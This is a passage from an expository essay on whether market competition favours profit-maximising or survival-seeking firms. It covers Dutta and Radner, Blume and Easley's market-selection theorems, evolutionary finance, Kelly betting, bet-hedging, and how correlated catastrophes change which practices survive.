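The fixed $5 million a year is worth about $94 million at a 5% interest rate, less than half of what a profit maximiser could pay out from the same start. It might therefore seem that nobody would invest in such a firm.

But investors compare the firm with their other opportunities, which may not be as good. Suppose the best alternative offers payouts worth $1.10 for each dollar invested. Investors will then put $84 million into any firm whose payouts are worth more than about $92 million, including the firm that pays $5 million a year. In Dutta and Radner's capital market, the return that investors can demand depends on the weakest project that still gets funding. The owner of a better project has a surplus after paying that return, and can take it as income or leave it in the firm as protection.

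They construct a policy that does this without costing investors anything. The owner copies the profit maximiser's decisions and passes on the investors' share of each payout, but leaves his own share in the firm. When the profit maximiser would have gone bankrupt, this firm may still have money, and from then on it pays out less than it earns on average.

For such firms to exist, some owners must care about survival for its own sake. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, found that many people do. Participants managed a cash account whose balance fluctuated randomly but tended to rise, and they set the level above which the computer would pay them the excess. They earned only the cash paid out before the round ended. Participants moved towards the most profitable level when it also gave good odds of survival, but they kept too much cash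 in the account to maximise profit, round after round, when that level carried a high risk of bankruptcy.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. In the paper's *Supplement* (2014), Oprea shows that an extremely risk-averse participant should have withdrawn everything immediately and gone bankrupt, because only withdrawn money was safe. The typical participant could have earned more on average, with less variation, by keeping less cash. These were short games for small stakes, so they provide little evidence about how common the bias is among company owners, but they make it plausible that some owners have it.

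Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter at regular intervals. Profit maximisers keep arriving, but they also keep failing, so their number levels off, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing. Eventually, almost all surviving firms belong to the second group, the opposite of what Friedman's argument predicts.

Firms that never fail can take centuries to become as numerous as profit maximisers, and few industries stay the same for that long. Suppose ten profit maximisers like the first firm in the table start up every year, each with capital at b*, along with one firm that will never fail. The number of maximisers levels off at around 1,210, so the permanent firms need about 1,200 years to match it. With the more variable earnings in the table's second row, they need about 260 years.

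### What the result depends on

**Raising new capital.** Dutta and Radner's firm fails because nobody adds capital when it runs out. In *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments*, Guérin, Mata and colleagues (2026) let shareholders add money, at a cost of more than a dollar for each dollar the firm receives. The best policy is either never to add money, in which case the firm eventually fails, or to add it every time capital reaches zero, in which case the firm never fails. Adding money is better if an extra dollar is worth more to a firm about to run out of capital than it costs to raise.

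The last column of the table gives that value for the example firms. Owners of the first firm should rescue it unless raising a dollar costs them more than $8.10, which seems implausibly high for a business known to be sound. Dutta and Radner reply that the cost may rise with each rescue until the owners give up. They also point out that investors who can't tell bad luck from bad management may prefer to close a firm after enough losses. In *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026), a firm that expects capital to become more expensive keeps a larger buffer, and its shareholders may add money before it runs short.

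Cheap refinancing protects a firm much better against a run of smaller losses than against a catastrophe. The example firm's future earnings are worth at most $200 million, so if a single loss leaves a shortfall larger than that, its owners will abandon the firm even if new capital costs nothing extra to raise.

An owner stops adding capital at b* because extra capital eventually earns less inside the firm than the interest rate. But the risky firm in the running example can reinvest any amount at 12%. If its owner discounts at 5%, paying out never makes sense and the maximum profit is infinite. Dutta and Radner rule out such cases by assuming decreasing returns, which seems reasonable for a large firm in a mature market but much less so for a young firm with room to grow.

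A firm that keeps accumulating capital is an obvious takeover target. Suppose the firm paying $5 million a year has built up $200 million. Those payouts are worth at most $100 million to its investors. A buyer could take out $116 million at once, leave the profit-maximising $84 million in place, and still own a business worth $200 million. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model but suggest that high takeover costs would protect cautious firms, and that moderate costs would limit hoarding without ending it. Because the buyer's gain is so large, takeovers look like the most serious threat to their conclusion, at least for firms whose shares anyone can buy.

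If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would have no reason to fund firms that don't maximise profit. Dutta and Radner show that any delay in copying leaves some room for such firms, but a short delay leaves little because the better projects then have only a small advantage to spend on safety.

The model also leaves out competition for customers. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* by Schaffer showed that when firms have market power, one can outlast its rivals by giving up profit in a way that hurts them more than itself. This is another reason Friedman's claim fails, but it doesn't favour careful firms, because a reckless price cut can do the same harm to rivals.

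### Most of the firms or most of the money?

Dutta and Radner's conclusion is about the number of firms. Dutta and Sundaram's *Survival and the art of profit maximization* (2001, republished as a book chapter in 2003) also covers how much wealth each kind of firm holds. Its model has two populations whose members meet repeatedly in random pairs and can go bankrupt in any encounter. Members of one population maximise expected profit in each encounter, while members of the other maximise their chance of surviving it.

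Neither population dies out. Those who aim to survive always make up more than half of the total and can make up nearly all of it. But the profit maximisers always hold at least half the wealth, and their share can approach 100%. A market could therefore consist almost entirely of cautious firms while the few profit maximisers that happened to survive own nearly everything.

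## Do markets select whoever grows fastest in the long run?

So far each firm's growth has depended only on its own choices and luck, but in a market it also depends on what everyone else does. When many investors want the same asset, its price rises and they all earn less from it, so a practice that compounds well for one investor may compound badly once it becomes popular. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley began asking in 1981 whether such markets move wealth towards people who make good decisions. They found that wealth goes to the investor whose share of it grows fastest, who may not be the one who judges risks most accurately.

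### Two traders and a catastrophe

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) explain the mechanism with a market in which each period has one of two outcomes. Suppose each year is either ordinary or catastrophic, and the true chance of a catastrophe is 2%. Traders can buy one claim that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe and another that pays $1 if there isn't. They all spend the same fraction of their wealth each year and follow Kelly's rule with the rest, dividing it between the two claims in proportion to the chances they assign. This rule maximises a trader's growth rate if the trader has the chances right.

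The price of each claim is then the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by wealth. Suppose an accurate trader puts the catastrophe rate at 2%, an optimist puts it at 0.5%, and they start with equal wealth. The optimist thinks cover against a catastrophe is overpriced, so the accurate trader holds most of it. In each ordinary year, the optimist gains 1.5% relative to the accurate trader. In a catastrophe, the optimist's relative wealth falls by three-quarters.

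| Point in time | Optimist's share of wealth | Price of $1 of catastrophe cover |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.25 cents |
| After 30 ordinary years | 61% | 1.08 cents |
| After a catastrophe in the next year | 28% | 1.58 cents |

During the quiet years, cover gets cheaper although the danger stays the same, because the optimist's estimate has more weight in the price. But a typical fifty years contain 49 ordinary years and one catastrophic year, which together cut the optimist's relative wealth by nearly half. Over a long enough period, the optimist's relative wealth falls towards zero and the price of cover converges on 2 cents. A trader who thought a catastrophe impossible would gain 2% a year relative to the accurate trader, then lose everything in the first catastrophe.

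Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this market change exactly as a statistician's confidence in competing hypotheses would change under Bayes' rule. But the market can't arrive at an estimate better than the best one its traders hold. If nobody knows the true rate, wealth goes to the trader whose estimate is closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler distance

I = Σ p ln(p/q),

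where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the trader's estimate, and the sum runs over all outcomes. In this market, I is also the amount by which the trader's growth rate falls short of an accurate trader's.

By this measure, overestimating the rate of a rare catastrophe hurts a trader more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true rate is 2% a year, a trader who puts it at 0.5% falls behind by 1.3% a year. One who puts it at 8% falls behind by 3.4% a year, because they lose money on excess cover in every year without a catastrophe. If these are the only two traders, the one who underestimates the rate eventually owns everything, and the price of cover settles at a quarter of its correct level.

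### Rules, beliefs and savings

In their first theorem on this subject, Blume and Easley (1992) showed that among traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth, anyone who maximises the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually holds all the wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, stresses the other half of their result, that if nobody follows this rule, the people who predict best need not prosper most. A trader who knows the odds perfectly can still bet too timidly or too boldly. Such a trader may be rational in the economist's sense, choosing what best suits their taste for risk, and still lose everything to somebody who follows a rule that no rational person would choose.

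Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save. If they discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to any economy with *complete markets*, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome, provided its total resources stay within fixed bounds. In such an economy, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect survival.

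That is surprising, given how much the attitude to risk mattered in the 1992 result. The explanation lies in how people trade when they disagree. The optimist regards a century with two catastrophes as very unlikely, and so sells most of what they would own in such a century in exchange for more wealth in quieter ones. The accurate trader is happy to buy. They go on trading until, for every possible history,

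(optimist's marginal utility) / (accurate trader's marginal utility) = constant × (accurate trader's probability) / (optimist's probability),

where marginal utility is the value to a person of a little more consumption. As the years pass, the accurate trader's probability for the history that actually happens becomes vastly larger than the optimist's. The optimist's marginal utility must then rise without limit, and with limited resources in the economy that can only mean that the optimist's consumption falls towards zero. Taste for risk affects how fast it falls, but not whether it does.

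Traders who start out ignorant can survive too if they learn. Blume and Easley show that among equally patient traders who use Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth, those with more quantities to estimate learn more slowly and eventually vanish. This selection is very weak. With logarithmic utility, if a trader has one extra quantity to estimate, their relative wealth falls roughly as one over the square root of elapsed time.

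### When the accurate trader loses

If people differ in patience, accuracy alone no longer determines who survives under the complete-markets theorem. Each trader has a *survival index*, ln β − I, where β is the weight the trader gives next year relative to this year, and only traders with the highest index can survive. With logarithmic utility, β is also the fraction of wealth the trader saves. Suppose the accurate trader saves 95% of their wealth each year. The optimist, who underestimates the catastrophe rate fourfold, will outlast them by saving more than 96.2%. Once the optimist owns nearly everything, the price of cover remains permanently wrong.

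Growth also matters in an economy that can grow without limit. Suppose both traders are equally patient and the economy grows 2% a year. If the optimist has logarithmic utility and the accurate trader has twice as much relative risk aversion, the optimist takes over. Blume and Easley warn against attributing this to a willingness to take risks, since the same thing could happen in a world without chance. In the standard utility functions, the same number measures a person's aversion to risk and their dislike of unequal consumption in different years. A person with a high number who expects to be richer later wants to spend more now, and therefore saves less.

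Incomplete markets cause a more serious problem. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an asset doubles investors' money every period. One investor knows this, and another believes that it triples their money. Given their preferences, the first saves 25% of their wealth each period and the second saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so if they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor has only 2.5% of their combined wealth nine periods later. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but the cause is general. The accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist's mistake. If they could trade a claim that paid only when the asset doubled, the optimist would sell it far too cheaply and go broke. Accurate traders with logarithmic utility are a partial exception, which Blume and Easley credit to Sandroni, because they have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

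The incomplete case is much more realistic for business practices. A careful firm that thinks a rival's safeguards are inadequate usually can't buy a claim that pays out when they fail. Investors can sometimes bet against a listed company's shares, but share prices also move for many other reasons, and the bet can lose money for decades before a rare catastrophe makes it pay off.

In 1991 Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that risk-takers could survive as a group even if each one's share of wealth eventually vanishes. They wrote about "noise traders", investors who take too much risk because they underestimate it, and argued that a few lucky ones would grow fast enough to raise the whole group's share. Blume and Easley reply that this confuses the limit of infinitely many traders with the limit of infinite time. With infinitely many noise traders, some are always lucky enough, but with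 any fixed number, however large, each one's share eventually vanishes and so does the group's.

Their mathematics is right, but "eventually" can be a very long time. If a thousand risky firms each have an independent 2% chance of catastrophe every year, it takes about 340 years for the expected number of firms that have never had a catastrophe to fall to one.

### When investors share the payoffs

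Evolutionary finance, developed by Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens, Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé and others, starts from investment rules and does not assume that investors are rational. They may copy each other or follow habit. Each asset has a random payoff, which investors divide in proportion to the money they put in, so a crowded asset pays each of them less.

With Rabah Amir, they found a simple rule for investing in such a market, which is to divide money among the assets in proportion to each one's expected share of total payoffs. If everybody reinvests the same fraction of their winnings, an investor who follows this rule drives out all the others, provided that none of them ends up holding the same portfolio as the market as a whole. Like Kelly's gambler, the investor bets according to the probabilities and ignores current prices.

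For example, suppose a risky line of business pays investors $60 million in ordinary years and nothing in a catastrophe, while a safe line pays $40 million every year. With a catastrophe rate of 2%, the risky line's expected share of total payoffs is 0.98 × 60%, or 58.8%, so an investor following the rule puts 58.8% of their money there and 41.2% in the safe line. Suppose this investor has $50 million, and the only other investor puts $50 million entirely into the risky line. In an ordinary year, the first investor collects $62 million and the second $38 million. The second investor falls behind immediately, even without a catastrophe, because they split the risky line's payoff with the first and get none of the safe line's.

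Zhitlukhin (2019), in *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition*, proved a similar result for payoffs that may arrive at any moment and follow almost any random pattern. An investor who uses a survival strategy always keeps their share of total wealth above some positive level, whatever other investors do, and doesn't need to know their plans. No competitor's wealth can grow faster in the long run. The strategy resembles Kelly's, but an investor can't find it by maximising the growth of one portfolio in isolation, because that growth depends on what others buy.

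These results suggest that prices can protect careful investors, because safety pays better when more people neglect it. But this protection depends on how the investors divide the payoffs, and the effect is often reversed for firms that sell to customers. If risky firms pass on their savings as lower prices, a careful firm has to cut its own prices or lose business, like 20th Century's rivals. It benefits from being one of the few careful firms only if customers can recognise its safety and will pay for it.

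### Competing for position

The theorems describe what happens to people who follow various rules, but people who care about their rank may choose different rules. Fund managers compete for places in league tables, and start-ups for market share. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, studied an investor who wants to maximise their expected share of the combined wealth they and one rival hold.

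In their main example, a risky asset doubles or halves each period with equal probability, while cash stays constant. Kelly's rule is to keep half of one's wealth in the risky asset, and wealth then grows about 6% a period over the long run. If someone holds only the risky asset, their wealth doesn't grow over the long run, since each halving cancels a doubling.

Suppose the investor starts with 20% of the combined wealth and the rival holds only cash. If the investor puts everything into the risky asset, their share becomes 33.3% when it doubles and 11.1% when it halves, an average of 22.2%. If they follow Kelly's rule, their share becomes 27.3% or 15.8%, an average of 21.5%. Putting everything into the risky asset, which is twice what Kelly's rule recommends, maximises their expected share after one period. An investor who starts with 80% maximises it by putting in only about 30% of their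 wealth.

A small investor hardly affects total wealth, so their share is almost proportional to their own wealth, and maximising their expected share is almost the same as maximising their average return. A dominant investor's share can't rise much further but can fall a long way. Lo and colleagues found that if the rival departs slightly from Kelly's rule, a smaller investor should depart in the opposite direction and a larger one in the same direction. If the rival follows the rule exactly, the investor should too, whatever their size. Over an unlimited period, the investor with the higher growth rate ends up with almost all the wealth.

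The same arithmetic applies to the risky practice that brings 12% growth in ordinary years and total loss in a catastrophe. A newcomer with 5% of an industry's capital raises its expected share to 5.2% after a year if it adopts the practice against a careful rival. An incumbent with 95% would lower its expected share to 93.4% by doing the same. So backers who judge a newcomer by its share after a year or two will want it to take a risk that would be foolish for the incumbent, even though continued use of the practice makes ruin certain.

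A firm's position relative to its rivals can also matter more than its profit when rivals can hurt one another, as in Schaffer's model. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that even selection in favour of profit-maximising firms need not produce an efficient economy. As firms reinvest their earnings, capital moves among them, changing prices and which firms are most profitable. This process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

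### The adaptive markets hypothesis

Most of these theorems cover only how wealth moves between people with fixed ways of deciding or learning. Blume and Easley deliberately leave out copying. They think that wealth changes hands faster than people learn from one another in busy financial markets, but that learning may be faster in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York. Business practices are probably closer to the housing case, because a firm can copy a competitor's practice within months, while the competitor may take decades to outgrow that firm.

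Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, gives learning a central place in his account of markets. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) offered a way to reconcile the theory that prices reflect all available information with the view that fear and greed drive markets. *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012) describes investors as intelligent but fallible people who learn from and adapt to changing economic conditions. Markets are therefore usually competitive but not always efficient, and their efficiency depends on conditions and on who is investing. One implication is that the reward for taking risk can be negative.

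Lo set out the hypothesis in a 2017 book, in which he calls survival the ultimate force behind competition, innovation and adaptation. Under the hypothesis, people rely on rules of thumb and revise them after bad results. Much of his evidence is behaviour that the older theory struggles to explain. For example, people often bet on each outcome in proportion to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one, and so do ants, fish, pigeons and rats. In a simulation by Lo and Thomas Brennan, populations that divided their bets this way outlasted ones that always bet on the most likely outcome. Lo also discusses the "quant crash" of August 2007, when a trading strategy suddenly stopped working for a time after banks and hedge funds had adopted it on a huge scale.

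Such cases fit the hypothesis but don't test it severely. Laurence Siegel makes this criticism in *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017). He admires the book but argues that it contains no theory, because it doesn't specify what would prove it wrong. The main prediction he can find is that some assets have more efficient prices than others, which hardly anyone would dispute. He contrasts Treasury bonds, which everyone values with the same formula, with ancient Greek vases, which have few potential buyers. A formal model could produce sharper predictions, and Lo's page at MIT lists an evolutionary model of asset prices among his recent projects.

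The hypothesis gives little reason to expect markets to penalise hidden tail risk in advance. Investors revise their rules after bad results, and a practice with tail risk produces no bad results until the catastrophe happens. Until then, the practice spreads as investors learn from its good results. Markets penalise it when the catastrophe happens, or earlier if something like a near miss or a similar firm's collapse reveals the danger.

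This can happen even if the environment doesn't change. In the market with two traders, the catastrophe rate was 2% a year throughout. The chance of thirty years without a catastrophe is 55% at that rate and 86% at the optimist's estimate of 0.5%. The quiet years therefore count as evidence for the optimist's view by a factor of almost 1.6, and the optimist's wealth outgrew the accurate trader's by the same factor. A sensible observer who didn't know the true rate would have moved towards the optimist's view by the time the catastrophe came.

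## Does it matter whether failures strike all firms at once?

Whether competition spreads or eliminates a practice used by hundreds of firms can depend on whether failures strike separately, like warehouse fires, or all at once, like the Northridge earthquake. A firm with a 2% catastrophe rate has the same odds of disaster in either case.

### The same odds, two growth rates

Suppose a thousand equal firms use the risky practice. Each grows 12% in an ordinary year and has a 2% chance of losing 99% of its capital.

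If the failures are *independent*, about 20 of the firms have a catastrophe every year while the other 980 grow. Their combined capital grows by about 9.8%, year after year, which is the practice's average return. If the failures are *common*, all the firms have their catastrophe in the same year. The group's capital then behaves exactly like one firm's and compounds at only 1.9%. In logarithms, the two growth rates are

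independent: ln(0.98 × 1.12 + 0.02 × 0.01) = 0.093

common: 0.98 × ln(1.12) + 0.02 × ln(0.01) = 0.019

If firms fail independently, good and bad outcomes average out across firms within each year, before returns compound. If all firms fail at once, outcomes can average out only over time, and a single catastrophe reduces the whole group's capital to a tiny fraction. Over fifty years, the group's capital grows about 106-fold with independent failures, but only 2.6-fold with one common catastrophe. Careful firms' capital grows 5% a year, or 11-fold over the same period.

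When failures are independent, the group keeps growing steadily at its average return only if other firms replace the ones it loses. Among animals, reproduction does this automatically, because each offspring faces its own risks. But a firm that doubles in size is still one firm, and one catastrophe can hit all of it. Without replacements, only about 130 of the thousand firms would get through a century untouched, and the group's results would depend on fewer and fewer separate risks. Replacements can come from survivors dividing their capital among separate companies, investors funding new ones, or other firms copying the practice.

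Many real failures come in clusters, for example among firms that share a supplier, a reinsurer or an AI model. In the table below, each firm's catastrophe rate is always 2% and every catastrophe is a total loss, but the number of firms that fail together varies. The table assumes the survivors' capital spreads across many firms again before the next bad year.

| Share of users ruined in a bad year | Average time between bad years | Long-run growth of the group |
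|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 9.8% a year |
| 10% | 5 years | 9.7% |
| 50% | 25 years | 8.9% |
| 90% | 45 years | 6.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 years | 2.1% |
| 100% | 50 years | certain ruin |

As a group, firms that use the practice fall behind the careful firms only if a single event ruins more than about 95% of them. Losing half of them at once would be a historic disaster in most industries, but the group would still come out ahead in the long run.

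### Bet-hedging

Biologists have studied this problem for decades, because populations multiply as capital does. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, notes that a line with two offspring in every generation outgrows one that alternates between three and one, though both average two. The usual measure of such growth is the *geometric mean*, the constant multiplier that would give the same final total. Its logarithm is the growth rate.

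*Bet-hedging* is a strategy that raises a lineage's geometric mean at the expense of its ordinary average. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two forms. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual does moderately well in all conditions, much like the careful firm. In diversifying bet-hedging, individuals of the same type differ from one another, so no single set of conditions hurts them all. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* describes how desert annuals do this with their seeds. A plant would have more offspring next year if all its seeds germinated, but some stay dormant even in good conditions, and these survive if a drought kills the rest.

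A high geometric mean doesn't guarantee survival over any particular period. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that start with 100 individuals and can die out. One set of populations could divide their offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a poorer, safe one. Using both habitats gave the best chance of survival, but the best division depended on the number of generations considered. They also found that populations survive much more often when their members scatter and live through different sequences of good and bad years.

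The economist Arthur Robson applied the same mathematics to how evolution shapes attitudes to risk. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) shows that when the environment varies at random, evolution favors the type that is less averse to independent risks than to risks everyone shares. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) likens independent risks to each person flipping their own coin, and shared risks to one coin deciding everyone's fate. In one of its examples, a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year kills 97% of a population. This adds only about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but it cuts the population's long-run growth by about 3.5 points.

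Later work narrowed Robson's result. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, found that evolution favours the same attitude to shared and independent risks when birth and death rates change gradually, but less tolerance of shared risk when there are disasters. Any gradual change is small over a short enough interval, and for small changes the logarithm hardly differs from a simple average, so the two kinds of risk can affect growth equally. A sudden disaster causes the same loss however short the interval, so the difference between them remains. Ruinous business losses are disasters in this sense, so Robson's distinction applies to them. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, showed that the difference also arises without disasters if individuals must reach a certain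 age before they reproduce.

People seem to dislike shared risks slightly more than risks they face alone. Robson and Robalino describe experiments from 2024 in which participants earned money for each box they stacked, up to 50, but lost everything if a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Alone, they stacked 19.5 boxes on average. They stacked fewer when the same shot also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even when their own choice had no effect on what those people earned. The change was about as large as the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. An effect of this size would do little to restrain a manager whose competitors were all profiting from a risky practice.

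### Why a population might randomise

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo built a simple model of behaviour under shared risk. In Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, each individual lives for one period, chooses between actions a and b, has some offspring and dies. It chooses a with probability f, and its offspring inherit the same f. Everyone who chooses a in a given generation has the same random number of offspring, x_a, and everyone who chooses b has x_b. In a large population of type f, a fraction f chooses a, so the type's growth rate is

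μ(f) = E[ln(f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b)].

The type with the highest growth rate eventually takes over. It mixes the two actions if

E[x_a/x_b] > 1 and E[x_b/x_a] > 1.

If a small fraction of a population that always chooses a switches to b, the growth rate changes by E[x_b/x_a] − 1 per unit of that fraction, so the switch raises the growth rate when E[x_b/x_a] > 1. Similarly, if the population always chooses b, switching a small fraction to a raises the growth rate when E[x_a/x_b] > 1. If both inequalities hold, neither pure population grows fastest.

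Suppose choice a yields three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, while choice b yields three exactly when a yields none. Choosing a gives an individual the best chance of reproducing, but a population that always chooses it dies out the first time a fails. The type that grows fastest in the long run chooses a 60% of the time and multiplies about 1.53-fold per generation. If each individual's outcome were independent, always choosing a would be best, and the population would multiply 1.8-fold per generation. After 50 generations, that population would be about 3,325 times as large as the fastest-growing type under shared risk.

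The model also covers a choice between a risky action and a safe one. A population grows fastest by mixing the two when the safe payoff lies between the risky action's arithmetic mean and its harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of one over the payoff. The careful firm multiplies its capital by 1.05. If a common catastrophe takes half of the risky firms' capital, their harmonic mean is 1.093, so the fastest-growing population uses only the risky practice. If the catastrophe takes 90%, the harmonic mean drops to 0.93, and the fastest-growing population has 78% of its members using the risky practice. If the catastrophe takes everything, that share is 68%. This is also the Kelly share for a single firm, because a population that divides its members between two practices compounds like a firm that divides its business between them.

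But the benefit of mixing goes to the lineage, and most firms don't belong to one. An owner whose company fails gains nothing from the survival of an unrelated company that chose differently. The model better fits an investor with many holdings or a parent company whose subsidiaries can go bankrupt separately. Brennan and Lo also deliberately leave out learning, communication and strategic behaviour, which all matter a great deal in business.

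### The advantage of being rare

Frank starts from relative success, which in business means market share. A practice gains share only by doing better than the market average, and a practice that most firms already use largely determines that average. Suppose practice 1 has share q₁, average success μ₁ and variance σ₁², and ρ₁ is the correlation between the results of two firms that use it. Practice 2 has the corresponding values, and the two practices' results are unrelated to each other. If fluctuations are small and average success is close to one, practice 1 tends to gain share when

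μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂².

Variation in individual firms' results hurts a practice only in proportion to how correlated those results are among its users and how common the practice already is. When the correlation is close to zero, the practice with the higher average wins, however much its users' results vary. A rare practice is barely hurt by its variability, even if all its users fail together. Frank suggests applying this to investment strategies, and notes that economists had paid little attention to risk in relation to market share.

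The formula is unreliable for ruinous losses, because those aren't small fluctuations. But the calculation that raised a newcomer's expected share and lowered an incumbent's also works for all the risky practice's users together, if a common catastrophe destroys their capital. If they hold a share q of the industry's capital and careful firms hold the rest, their expected share next year is

0.98 × 1.12q / (1.05 + 0.07q),

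which is larger than q as long as q is below 68%. This is the same 68% that maximised the growth of Brennan and Lo's population. Below that level the practice tends to spread, and above it the practice tends to lose share.

The advantage of being rare doesn't produce a stable balance. The first catastrophe that hits every firm using the practice takes its share to zero, whether it was 5% or 95%. Frank explains that in a single population one type usually takes over eventually, despite this advantage. Both types can persist if there are many separate places, each with its own competition and its own good and bad years. Similarly, an earthquake that ruins the thinly reserved insurers in one region doesn't harm those in another, which can later expand into the damaged market.

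### Kuhle's rational firms

In the cases so far, common failures have threatened only firms that took the riskier option. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, shows that such failures can also destroy firms that all choose the safer option. In Kuhle's example, one ferry is well maintained and another leaks. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while irrational passengers board either. If the sound ferry sinks, no rational passenger survives, but some irrational ones do.

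In the formal model, entrepreneurs choose between technologies A and B in every period. A is the right choice with probability P > 1/2, and B is right otherwise. Everyone who chose wrongly goes out of business. Each entrepreneur has a fixed probability φ of choosing A, and rational entrepreneurs have φ = 1. Rational entrepreneurs all survive t periods with probability P^t and otherwise all fail, so the whole group eventually disappears. The same happens to those who always choose B. For every type in between, a fraction φ survives when A is right and 1 − φ when B is right, so some members always remain.

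If A is right 98% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it never fails in fifty periods. In that case, a million rational entrepreneurs, who always choose A, would all survive, while only about 5,000 of a million who choose A 90% of the time would. If A fails once, no rational entrepreneurs survive, but about 570 of the others do. Choosing inconsistently is therefore a terrible policy for an entrepreneur who wants to stay in business. It keeps the type from dying out only because the model assumes infinitely many entrepreneurs of each type. Starting from a million, the inconsistent type would typically die out too, after about 90 periods. Kuhle acknowledges that the population shrinks over time and that the model contains no safe option.

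That missing option limits what the result means for the careful firm, which is assumed to have no catastrophes. The model applies to such a firm only if its safeguards can fail. For instance, if every cautious insurer buys cover from the same reinsurer, their caution exposes them all to that reinsurer's failure. Kuhle obtains a similar result for fund managers. Those who diversify properly all hold the whole market, so one severe crash can close all their funds, while some managers who bet everything on a single randomly chosen asset survive.

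Unlike the entrepreneurs in Kuhle's model, real firms can also gain when others fail, which gives them a reason to choose differently. Suppose the survivors divide a fixed amount of revenue. If every other firm has chosen A, a lone firm that chooses B has only a 2% chance of surviving, but if it survives, it receives all the revenue. Firms that maximise expected revenue would keep switching to B until 2% of them used it, when both choices would have the same expected revenue. Self-interest can therefore produce the diversity that Kuhle's rational agents lack, provided investors will back a firm that will probably fail.

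### Which practices competition can remove

Selection is weakest against practices whose failures are independent. If each catastrophe is a total loss, a practice that ruins 6% of its users every year still outgrows the careful firms, because its average return is 5.3%. More than half of the firms using it would fail within twelve years. These failures would be visible, with about 60 bankruptcies per thousand users in the first year, but new and surviving firms would keep the practice growing. Similarly, in biological simulations, risk-prone behaviour evolved when individuals' outcomes were less correlated (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019, *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*).

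An investor who owns shares in all thousand firms may be content with this, because the practice earns more than caution even counting the bankruptcies. Whether anyone else should be content depends on how much of the damage falls on customers, employees and the public, whose losses don't appear in the firms' returns.

Selection is much more powerful when failures strike all firms at once, but it acts only when the catastrophe comes. Until then no firm fails, and a thousand firms' clean records contain no more information about the catastrophe rate than one firm's record. If failures were independent, a single year's results from a thousand firms would give a fair estimate of that rate.

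Suppose firms using the risky practice start with 10% of an industry's capital and grow at 12% a year, while careful firms grow at 5%. After 35 years without a catastrophe, the risky firms hold just over half of the industry's capital. If they all then lose everything at once and no government rescues them, competition has removed the practice, but the industry has lost more than half of its capital.

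## Will careful firms be driven out before risky ones fail?

If a practice will eventually ruin every firm that uses it, a careful firm only has to outlast those firms. But the careful firm may close, sell itself or give up its safeguards before any catastrophe happens.

### A race between two events

Let the two firms start at the same size, and let a catastrophe destroy the risky firm completely. The careful firm drops out once its rival is K times as large. In ordinary years, the ratio of their sizes grows at a steady rate g, which is the growth gap measured in logarithms. For growth of 12% and 5%, g is ln(1.12/1.05), or 0.0645. The ratio therefore reaches K after

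T = ln(K)/g

years. If catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance that none arrives in that time is e^(−λT), which equals K^(−λ/g). The chance that ruin comes first is

1 − K^(−λ/g).

With K = 9, the careful firm drops out when its share of the two firms' combined capital falls to a tenth. In the running example that takes 34 years, and the chance that the risky firm is ruined first is about 50%. If the risky firm grows 30% a year instead of 12%, the careful firm drops out after about 10 years, and the chance falls to 19%.

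| Risky firm's growth in ordinary years | Years until it is 9 times as large | Chance ruin comes first, K = 3 | K = 9 | K = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 78 | 55% | 79% | 96% |
| 12% | 34 | 29% | 50% | 76% |
| 20% | 16 | 15% | 28% | 50% |
| 30% | 10 | 10% | 19% | 35% |

For a given K, the careful firm's odds depend only on the ratio of the catastrophe rate to the growth gap. If a practice doubles both, the odds stay the same. So the practices most likely to drive out careful firms are those that save a lot of money relative to their danger, even if every firm that uses them will eventually fail.

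A careful firm is much less likely to survive against several risky rivals if their failures are independent. Against ten, it survives only if all ten fail within the 34 years, and the chance of that is below 0.1%. If a single catastrophe would ruin all ten, the chance is 50%, the same as against one rival. Shared failures therefore give a careful firm its best chance of outlasting its rivals, though they also do the most damage to the industry's capital.

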